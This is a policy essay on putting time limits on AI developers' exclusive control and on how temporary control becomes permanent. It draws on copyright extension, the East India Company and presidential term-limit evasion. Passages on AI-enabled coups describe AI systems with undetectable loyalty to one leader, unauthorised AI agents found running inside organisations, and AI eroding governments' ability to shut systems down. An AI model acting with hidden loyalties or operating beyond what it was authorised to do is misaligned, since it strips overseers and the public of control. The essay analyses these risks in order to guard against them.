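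He also argues that this would spread ownership more widely than nationalisation. On the Gini index, where 0 means everyone has an equal share and 1 means one person has everything, he estimates global share ownership at 0.90 to 0.92. A project owned equally by all Americans and nobody else would score about 0.96. But this comparison is better suited to wealth than to power. In one version of the model, founders could hold shares with 1,000 votes each. If those were 1 per cent of all shares and the rest had one vote each, the founders would have 91 per cent of the votes.

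The larger difficulty is that the company's defences against seizure would also help it resist expiry. If the company had moved its weights abroad before its right ended in 2041, the government might be unable to collect them. A senator who owned $1 million of its shares would have the same reason to oppose nationalisation and to vote for extending the company's term. Bostrom intends the model mainly for the period before superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) and expects governance to change fundamentally after that, but he gives no date on which the company's protection would end.

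A government could put an expiry date on its promise not to take over an AI company. It might promise not to do so before 2041, and in the same contract the company might agree to hand over its weights on that date at a price set by a formula. A neutral country could hold a copy of the weights. This would protect investors against a change of terms without requiring the public to give up its claim forever. Jefferson denied that a legislature could bind later generations, but a 15-year promise would fall within his 19-year limit.

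### Where a term becomes a taking

The simplest case is a law passed in 2027 that gives developers a ten-year right to control any model they train from 2028 onwards. Developers know the limit before they spend any money, and those who dislike it can build something else. If the government instead waits until 2035 and then ends the right to a 2028 model without warning, it takes something that the developer had reason to count on. The developer then has a much stronger claim to compensation, even though it loses the right only three years earlier than it would have under the 2027 law.

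American dams show that the two can be hard to tell apart even when everyone knows the expiry date. In December 1994 the commission announced that it could refuse to relicense a dam and order the owner to close or remove it at the owner's expense. Swiger and colleagues, who argue the owners' side, reply that a licence is a contract, and that both parties expected the owner to receive either a new licence on reasonable terms or payment. The commission answered that without this power it would have to accept severe environmental damage to protect even a barely profitable dam.

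The owners have a good case about the cost of removal, since Congress had debated what to pay them but not what to charge them. Their case against strict new conditions is weaker, because Merrill, whose testimony Swiger and colleagues rely on, also said that later licences would come with whatever conditions the law then prescribed. An AI law could avoid most of this dispute by stating what the developer will be owed on the last day, what it will have to pay for, and whether it has a right to ask for more time.

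A government might also reduce a right's value before buying it. In August 2026 California sued the Trump administration over offshore wind leases, alleging that it lowered their value and then made the developers an "unrefusable offer" (DiGangi, 2026, *California sues Trump administration over offshore wind 'extortion racket'*). No court has tested this claim yet, but the same tactic would work under the dam formula because the price can't exceed fair value. A regulator could restrict an AI company's data centres, wait for their market price to fall and buy them cheaply. Arbitrators could prevent this by valuing the data centres as if the restrictions did not exist, unless the company's own misconduct had caused the restrictions.

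If a government spends 30 years renewing every developer's right, investors will start paying for shares as if the right were permanent. The first developer to lose its right will then feel robbed, even though the law always included an expiry date. A rule that allowed only one extension would make it harder to defend the expectation that the right is permanent.

### Intelsat and a treaty with an end date

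Time limits can also apply to a government's control. Intelsat, an international consortium that built the first global satellite communications network, began in 1964 under interim agreements. These gave Comsat, an American company, the leading share and made it the system's manager. Definitive agreements in the 1970s reduced both its share and its role as manager. The interim agreements let the United States start quickly on terms it liked and let the other members renegotiate once the system existed. Comsat had little basis for calling the change expropriation, since the first agreements were openly temporary.

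MacAskill uses Intelsat as the model for a treaty under which countries would develop AGI in a joint project. The founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. They would hire one or more companies to build the system, but the project would own the resulting models. Members would need the project's permission to use more than 10^27 computing operations to train any other model. MacAskill presents the plan as tentative and expects many of the details to be wrong.

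Members would have to replace the treaty within five years of developing AGI or by 2045, whichever came sooner. AGI here means AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people at any level of expertise. If it were unclear whether an AI qualified, an expert committee would decide. The 2045 deadline limits what anyone could gain by disputing the definition, as the fixed date does in OpenAI and Microsoft's contract.

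One reason to make the arrangement explicitly temporary, according to Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026), is that if AI began to improve very quickly, the first project to build AGI could become a world government without anyone having planned it. Countries might accept American leadership for a few years to get a safer project, but they would be foolish to accept it permanently before knowing what the project would be able to do.

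The weak point is again what happens by default. The draft sets a deadline for agreeing new arrangements but has no provision for missing it. If the old treaty continued, the United States would keep 52 per cent of the equity, enough to win every ordinary vote. Amending the treaty takes two-thirds of the votes, so the United States, which has the most to lose from a new agreement, could block any change.

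The United States could even gain enough votes to pass major decisions alone. Outside investors may buy 23 per cent of the equity, but companies that buy it get no votes. If companies bought all 23 per cent and their shares did not count towards the total, the United States would have 52 of 77 votes, or 67.5 per cent. In MacAskill's summary of the plan, major decisions also need the agreement of two-thirds of the founding members, which would prevent this, but the draft treaty's voting clause omits that condition.

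Intelsat members that disliked the terms could also threaten to build an alternative network. Bostrom notes that the Soviet Union and other socialist countries built a rival satellite network, and that several countries launched national or regional systems. Under MacAskill's treaty, members would have given up independent frontier training, so a threat to leave would be less convincing just when they needed it to renegotiate.

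The treaty could make up for this by stating what happens if the deadline passes. For example, the American share of the votes might fall to 30 per cent until members agreed on something else, which would give the others the two-thirds they need to amend the treaty. The United States would then have a reason to negotiate before the deadline, and the other members would not need its consent afterwards. They would still need it to respect the result, because half of the project's computing power would be in the United States. MacAskill's plan gives the leaders of every founding country access to switches that can shut down the data centres. Using them might stop the United States from keeping the system for itself, but it would leave everyone without the system.

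## How temporary control becomes permanent, and what could prevent it

A price formula and a trained successor are useful only if the holder still has to obey the law when the expiry date arrives. Under lock-in it no longer does. A developer with a ten-year exclusive right could reach that point by four routes:

1. It persuades the legislature to lengthen the term.
2. It moves its advantage into a new product before the old right ends.
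3. Users and governments come to depend on it so heavily that nobody dares to enforce the limit.
4. It becomes too powerful for the state to enforce the limit at all.

A company can lawfully lobby and launch new products without wanting to rule anybody. Each model helps it build the next, which starts its own ten-year term, so the law could end every right on time without ever limiting the company. To do that, the law would need a limit that carries over from one model to the next, such as a cap on the total number of years a company may exclude others from its best systems.

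Dependence and power are harder to tell apart. If hospitals would have to close without the developer's model, the government can still enforce the limit but may decide that doing so would cause too much harm. If the developer's systems run the police and the army, the government may order enforcement but have nobody to carry it out. A country could move from the first situation to the second without anyone noticing when it happened.

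### Twenty more years of copyright

The US Constitution lets Congress protect authors' works for "limited Times". In 1998 Congress extended the copyright term by 20 years, to the author's life plus 70 years, or 95 years for works made for hire. The extension also covered existing works. Applegate notes in *Eldred v. Ashcroft* that many copyrights were about to expire, and that those on the earliest Mickey Mouse cartoons would have begun to run out at the end of 2003.

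Seventeen economists, five of them Nobel laureates, sent the Supreme Court a brief on the value of extending copyright by 20 years. *The Copyright Term Extension Act of 1998* (2002), by Akerlof, Arrow and colleagues, considers an author who lives for 30 years after writing a book and earns the same royalties every year. The old law would have protected the book for 80 years, and the new one protects it for 100. At an interest rate of 7 per cent, $1 a year for 80 years is worth $14.22 today. The extra 20 years add less than five cents, or 0.33 per cent. Since most books earn less as they age, the true gain is probably smaller. The brief found that extending copyright on existing works provided essentially no incentive to create them, because the work was already done.

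But by the same arithmetic, a 20-year extension would have raised the value of a copyright with one year left from 93 cents to $10.84 for each dollar of yearly royalties, a more than elevenfold increase. So owners of old rights that still earn money have the most to gain from an extension, and they gain most just before those rights expire.

A developer would be in the same position. If it earned $20 billion a year from its exclusive right, a ten-year extension would be worth more than $120 billion on the day it began, at a discount rate of 10 per cent. If 200 million users bore the cost equally, each would pay $100 a year, and few would campaign over that.

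Another brief in the case, *Brief Amici Curiae of the Progressive Intellectual Property Law* (2002), argued that people had urged Congress to lengthen copyright mainly for the sake of existing works. It asked the Court to strike down the extension only for those works. Congress could then have weighed the interests of authors and the public without pressure from the owners of existing copyrights.

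Congress also wanted American works to be protected longer in Europe, a reason that did not depend on incentives. European countries protected some foreign works only for as long as the works' home country did, so a longer American term extended protection there too. AI developers could make a similar argument if a rival country gave its own companies more time.

The Supreme Court upheld the extension in January 2003 by seven votes to two. It reasoned that a longer term was still a limited one, and that Congress had applied earlier extensions to existing works too. On this reading, "limited" rules out almost nothing except an explicitly perpetual term. Akerlof and colleagues had calculated that a perpetual copyright would be worth at most 0.12 per cent more than one lasting 100 years.

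Congress did not extend the term again, and the first Mickey Mouse cartoons entered the public domain in January 2024, 20 years later than they would have without lobbying. A 20-year delay did little harm for a cartoon, but it might give an AI developer enough time to make itself impossible to remove.

### The East India Company

The English East India Company began in 1600 with a royal charter that gave it a 15-year monopoly on English trade with Asia. By the late 18th century it ruled large parts of India, where it collected taxes and kept its own army. Parliament renewed its charter in 1793, 1813, 1833 and 1853.

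Each renewal gave the Company's opponents a date to prepare for. Before the 1813 renewal, merchants and manufacturers across Britain petitioned Parliament to open the Indian trade, partly because the war with Napoleon had closed much of Europe to them. Parliament ended the Company's monopoly on trade with India but let it keep its monopolies on tea and on trade with China. In 1833 Parliament ended those too, and the Company stopped trading.

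The Company nevertheless went on governing India. Its shareholders received a dividend of 10.5 per cent a year from Indian revenues. In 1853 Parliament renewed the Company's powers without setting a new end date. The Company lost them only in 1858, after a rebellion across northern India the year before.

The expiry dates therefore ended the Company's trade monopoly long before they affected its power over people. British merchants wanted the trade and could put pressure on Parliament, whereas the Indians the Company taxed had no vote there. Something similar could happen in AI if competitors were the main campaigners for a sunset clause. They might win the right to sell copies of a developer's model while the developer continued to run the police force's systems.

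Parliament was also well placed to enforce its decisions. The Company had some 200,000 soldiers by the early 19th century, but they were in India, while its directors and most of its shareholders were in Britain. An AI developer that ran the government's own systems would be much harder to discipline.

### Presidents who reached the end of their terms

Presidents have a fixed date for leaving, a strong temptation to stay and often some control over the police and the army. In *The Law and Politics of Presidential Term Limit Evasion* (2020), Versteeg, Horley and colleagues examined 234 cases since 2000, in 106 countries, in which a president's last permitted term ended. They found 60 attempts to get round the limit, 40 of which succeeded. That is 26 per cent of cases, although the study's summary gives the figure as about a third of the leaders who reached the end of their term.

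| Main method | Attempts | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Amend the constitution | 40 | 60% |
| Have the courts reinterpret the limit | 6 | 83% |
| Install a successor the president can control | 6 | 33% |
| Adopt a new constitution and restart the count | 5 | 100% |
| Delay the election | 3 | 100% |

None of these presidents simply ignored the constitution. In 46 of the 60 attempts, the leader had first come to power through a democratic election. Most of the failures came when large numbers of people resisted, as in Burkina Faso, where protesters burned down the parliament's chambers. The only court that stopped an attempt was Colombia's, which kept President Álvaro Uribe from a third term after he had already had the constitution changed to get a second. In 30 per cent of the successful attempts, courts helped keep the president in office.

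Versteeg and colleagues point out that an amendment is highly visible, which gives opponents something to organise against. Except for controlled successors, the quieter methods succeeded more often, but three successes in three attempts are too few to conclude much from.

The limit held in 194 of the 234 cases, or 83 per cent, partly because some leaders never tried to get round it. Jerry Rawlings of Ghana admitted that he had wanted to stay but said he knew an attempt would never succeed. Other presidents probably had no wish to stay. Outside the strongest democracies, about half of those who reached the end of their term tried to get round the limit.

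A developer has no constitution to amend, but it could use close equivalents of the other methods. It could call an updated model a new one and restart the time limit, as some presidents restarted their term counts under a new constitution. It could transfer its right to a company that its founders control, or ask a regulator to postpone the expiry date because of a security emergency. None of these would attract as much attention as a public vote to repeal the limit.

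### When refusal pays

A simple condition helps to explain why some holders leave and others do not. The numbers here are only an illustration. Let H be what the holder gains by complying, K the value of keeping control, F the penalty if it refuses and fails, and p the chance that refusal succeeds. The holder leaves if

H ≥ pK − (1 − p)F

The right-hand side is its expected gain from refusing. It does better by refusing when p, its chance of success, is greater than (H + F)/(K + F). If H is 10, F is 50 and K is 100, that threshold is 0.40. If the value of control, K, rises to 1,000 and nothing else changes, the threshold falls to about 0.06.

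| Situation | H | F | K | Refusal pays when p is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 10 | 50 | 100 | 0.40 |
| Control becomes ten times as valuable | 10 | 50 | 1,000 | 0.06 |
| The penalty rises to compensate | 10 | 650 | 1,000 | 0.40 |
| The reward for leaving rises instead | 370 | 50 | 1,000 | 0.40 |
| The holder lobbies and risks no penalty | 10 | 0 | 100 | 0.10 |
| It lobbies when control is worth ten times as much | 10 | 0 | 1,000 | 0.01 |

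Once control has become very valuable, the original balance of incentives is hard to restore. The penalty would have to be 13 times as large, and a government that needed the developer's systems might not dare to impose it. The reward for leaving would have to be 37 times as large, which is more than a third of what control is worth. It is easier to keep control from becoming so valuable in the first place.

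The last two rows show why holders prefer lawful methods. A company faces no fine for asking the legislature for more time, so when control is worth 1,000, even a 2 per cent chance of success makes asking worthwhile. A holder can also ask every year, and with a 5 per cent chance each time, it would have a 40 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in ten years.

One way to raise H without paying anybody is to let the holder come back later. In *Constitutional End Games* (2020), Dixon and Landau argue that would-be authoritarian presidents are more likely to obey a limit that forces them out only temporarily, because they can hope to return. The break also gives other political forces time to grow. A developer could likewise give up its exclusive right and compete for a new one on equal terms. The risk is that the holder keeps the real power during the break, as Vladimir Putin did after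 handing the Russian presidency to Dmitry Medvedev in 2008. Putin returned to the office in 2012.

Real people do not decide by formula, of course. Some holders would leave on principle, and others would refuse against hopeless odds.

### What AI adds

The value of control could rise quickly if AI systems speed up the research that produces their successors. Suppose a developer is three months ahead of its rivals and uses its best model only for its own research. With the model's help, it does 18 months' work each year. After two years it has done three years' work and its rivals have done two, so its lead has grown from three months to 15, measured at the rivals' pace. If a legislature had set a ten-year term on the assumption that leads would stay short, that assumption would be wrong long before the term ended.

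AI could also make it easier for someone to keep control after their time limit expires. Rulers have always needed other people to carry out their orders, and those people can refuse. The research organisation Forethought argues in its work on AI-enabled coups that AI could remove this check by replacing soldiers and officials with systems that obey a single leader, perhaps through a loyalty that nobody else can detect. If an order needs 100 officials and each has a 5 per cent chance of refusing, the chance that all of them comply is 0.6 per cent, but if AI cuts the number of officials to five, it rises to 77 per cent. These figures assume that each official decides independently. In reality people influence each other, but an order that needs fewer people is still generally easier to carry out.

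Inside a company, staff could also make a leader obey an expiry date by threatening to quit. OpenAI's staff used that threat for a different purpose in 2023, to bring back their chief executive, and it worked because the company could not run without them. A developer whose models did most of the engineering would have less to fear from a walkout.

When presidents failed to outstay their term limits, popular resistance was the main reason. It works partly because police officers are reluctant to attack large crowds of their fellow citizens, and a machine would have no such reluctance unless someone built it in. A developer could train its models to refuse illegal orders, but whoever controls the training could later remove the refusal. In *Who Can Say No?* (2026), Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues point to a related gap in Anthropic's published rules, which say its models must never resist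 being shut down. They think this is the right rule for the machine, but it doesn't settle who has the power to shut the models down or who is accountable for failing to do so.

Permanent rule has also been difficult because rulers die and their successors have other ideas. Forethought's "AGI and Lock-in" argues that this could change, because people can copy digital systems exactly and keep them running indefinitely. A founder could leave instructions that AI systems would keep enforcing long after her death. Jefferson assumed when he proposed his 19-year limit that the people who made a law would soon be gone, which would no longer hold with such a system.

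Government reliance on a few suppliers affects both the penalty and the chance of success. In *The Closing Window* (2026), Barnett examines how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI development and how easily they could reverse each pathway. He rates company influence as reversible and widespread dependence on AI as difficult to reverse. Barnett is mainly concerned with catastrophically dangerous AI, but a government that cannot restrain a developer for safety reasons will not be able to enforce an expiry date either.

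Barnett also finds no clear points of no return, and warns that governments may recognise a threshold only after crossing it. According to Rosenbacke and colleagues, this can happen because organisations give control away one delegation at a time, until nobody is in a position to say no. They cite a survey in which 82 per cent of organisations had found unapproved AI agents running. The figure is rough, because a company that sells control tools commissioned the survey. OpenAI provides better evidence. Its engineers saw unauthorised traffic from AI agents in May 2026 but did not understand its wider significance until an audit in July. If specialists can take two months to understand what their own systems are doing, a ministry could take years to notice that it no longer has an alternative supplier.

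Most of this is still a forecast. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign users, and the company disabled two of its newest models, so the state could still enforce its decisions. No developer was far ahead of the others, either. Both facts are reasons to set limits now, while a developer would probably have to obey them.

### Binding early and lapsing by default

A limit is easiest to impose before anyone depends on the developer, because control is then worth less and refusal is less likely to succeed. But legislators also know less about the technology then and may choose the wrong term. Barnett still recommends acting early, since nobody can see the point of no return in advance. A government could start with its own purchases by forbidding agencies to use an AI system for essential work unless the contract includes an end date and a tested way to switch. Rosenbacke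 and colleagues make a similar point about military AI, where legislatures can attach conditions to funding.

An early limit also has to survive later lobbying. The legislature could limit any extension to rights granted after it passes, as the second copyright brief recommended. In 1998 this rule would have removed most of the reason to lobby, because owners of old works would have gained nothing and those who created new ones only about 0.33 per cent. The rule would work less well for AI, because a developer that releases a new model every year would soon benefit from a longer term on future models. The limit on the company's total years of exclusivity therefore needs separate protection. The law could require two votes to change it, with a general election in between, as Sweden does for its constitution.

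The exclusive right should lapse if nobody acts, but the developer should have to keep serving its customers during the changeover. Presidential terms end by default and most presidents leave, but few owners lose their dams under licences that continue by default.

Emergencies need their own rule, since all three presidents who delayed an election stayed in office. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose a short emergency stop on a developer's activities that only an independent body could extend. The same design would work for a short emergency extension of a developer's right. A regulator might grant 60 days if a cyberattack made the handover dangerous, but only the independent body, not the regulator or the developer, could prolong it.

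A government also needs to choose a limit it can check. Barnett calls the verifiable deletion of model weights an unsolved problem, because training leaves copies on many machines and the weights of the top open models are only about one terabyte. A law that ordered a developer to give up every copy would be almost impossible to enforce. It is much easier to verify that the developer has given others a copy. Limits on what the developer trains next are also easier to verify, since training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, while running one takes only a few.

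### Extension only by outsiders

Whoever decides on an extension should not owe their position to the holder. When presidents wanted to stay in office, the judges who decided often did owe their positions to them, and the same problem arises if founders choose the people who can renew their votes. Rosenbacke and colleagues would ask who can fire the supervisor and who pays the supervisor's pension. They sketch an independent body of five to seven members with fixed three-year terms. No member would come from a laboratory or fund that the body judges, and no contributor would provide more than 20 per cent of its money. This body would only publish judgements on companies' answers about who holds control. A body that decided on extensions would need legal power, and developers would try much harder to influence it.

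A law could require both the legislature and an independent body to agree. If a developer had a 30 per cent chance of persuading each, and the decisions were independent, it would have a 9 per cent chance of persuading both. Under the earlier condition, lobbying would still be worth trying because it carries no penalty, but it would usually fail.

The independent body should include people who are affected by the developer's decisions but aren't its customers or competitors. Parliament, which renewed the East India Company's charter, represented British merchants but none of the Company's Indian subjects. For AI, this might mean seats for patients, job applicants and people the police have investigated with the system. A referendum would be more open, but the developer might win it easily if millions of people liked its assistant.

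### Smaller steps and easier exits

A government can also take control away in stages. In the illustration, a holder with control worth 1,000 gains by refusing to give it up if the chance of success is above 0.06. Suppose the law divides the control into four parts worth 250 each and imposes the full penalty of 50 for refusing to give up any one of them. If the reward for leaving is also divided by four, refusing a single stage benefits the holder only if the chance of success is above about 0.18. This works only if each stage goes ahead whatever happens to the others. If blocking one stage would stop all the later ones, the holder would fight that stage as hard as it would have fought losing all its control at once.

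The order in which powers end also matters. The East India Company lost its trade before its power to govern, but for AI it would be safer to end power over other people first. In the first stage, public agencies could receive copies of the model versions they use, so that the developer could no longer alter or switch off their systems. In the second stage, rivals could receive licences. Wider access to the weights could come last, if the model passed a safety test.

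Portability, the ability to move data and working methods to another supplier, makes dependence less dangerous. Since September 2025 the EU's Data Act has required cloud companies to let customers switch, and it bans switching charges from January 2027. But a legal right to switch is of little use to a hospital that has never tried switching. Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that a power to stop a system is only a claim until someone has used or tested it, and the same is true of the ability to switch. A tax office could run one week's work each year on a second supplier's model and publish how long the switch took. If that time grew from two days to two months, the government would have a warning while it could still act.

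Switching also requires another supplier. Rival suppliers make a holder's refusal less likely to succeed, because the state can carry on without that holder, but they don't prevent lobbying. Film studios and publishers compete with each other, yet they all gained from longer copyright, and AI developers might all support a longer term. Rivals that rent computing power from the same cloud company could also fail at the same time.

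Competition also conflicts with some of Barnett's advice. To keep AI hardware easy to monitor, Barnett recommends restricting small buyers' direct purchases of chips, encouraging them to rent computing power remotely, and keeping chip production concentrated. This would help the state restrain dangerous AI, but it would make smaller developers more dependent on a few large companies. A government that followed the advice would need to impose strict duties to serve on those companies, or it would lose its power over its main suppliers even as it protected its power over AI in general.

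### Deals that must come early

Most of these safeguards keep decisions open for later. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) argues that some binding deals are possible only while people do not know how things will turn out. For example, nobody can insure a house that has already burned down.

Its main example is a deal between the United States and China. Each thinks it has a 50 per cent chance of gaining a decisive advantage that would give it 10,000 units of resources and leave the other with one. Both care about proportional gains, so going from 10 units to 100 matters as much to them as going from 100 to 1,000. The gamble is therefore worth the same to each side as a guaranteed 100 units, and a deal that gave each of them 5,000 would be far better for both. If they wait until one side is 99 per cent sure of winning, that side will accept nothing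 below about 9,120 units, and once it has won, it has no reason to share anything.

Developers could make a similar deal about time limits. While five companies each have a fair chance of taking the lead, each has a reason to accept a limit on the winner, because the limit is more likely to protect it than to restrict it. Once one company leads, it would probably refuse the same limit. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest that such commitments should take effect only when a set number of laboratories have signed, so that none has to go first. They also warn that contracts are weakest when they are most needed, because a company that would lose a lot of money by stopping can withdraw, restructure or move its work abroad. The agreement would therefore need a law behind it fairly soon.

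Forethought accepts that early deals may also bind people to enormous decisions before they are wise enough to make them. It gives the example of Russia in the 1990s, where most citizens received vouchers for a share of the national wealth and sold them for trivial sums. It considers deals with expiry dates as a remedy. A deal covering only the resources likely to be useful within 20 years would limit the damage from a mistake, and a provision for review after 30 years may have made the 1959 Antarctic Treaty possible. But if both sides know a deal is about to end, they may race to gain the stronger position before they renegotiate, and the deal could collapse before it expires. The party that has become more powerful will also get better terms.

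An expiry date suits a right to exclude others better than a rule that protects people from domination. When a developer's exclusive right expires, other companies gain access and the developer can still compete. But if a ban on one company running all of a country's police systems were due to end in 2037, that company would have a strong incentive to prepare to take them over. Intelsat's members could safely make their first agreements temporary because they could still build other networks if the renegotiation failed. A ban like this should have no end date, though later generations should be able to change it through two votes with an election between them, the same procedure that protects the time limit itself.
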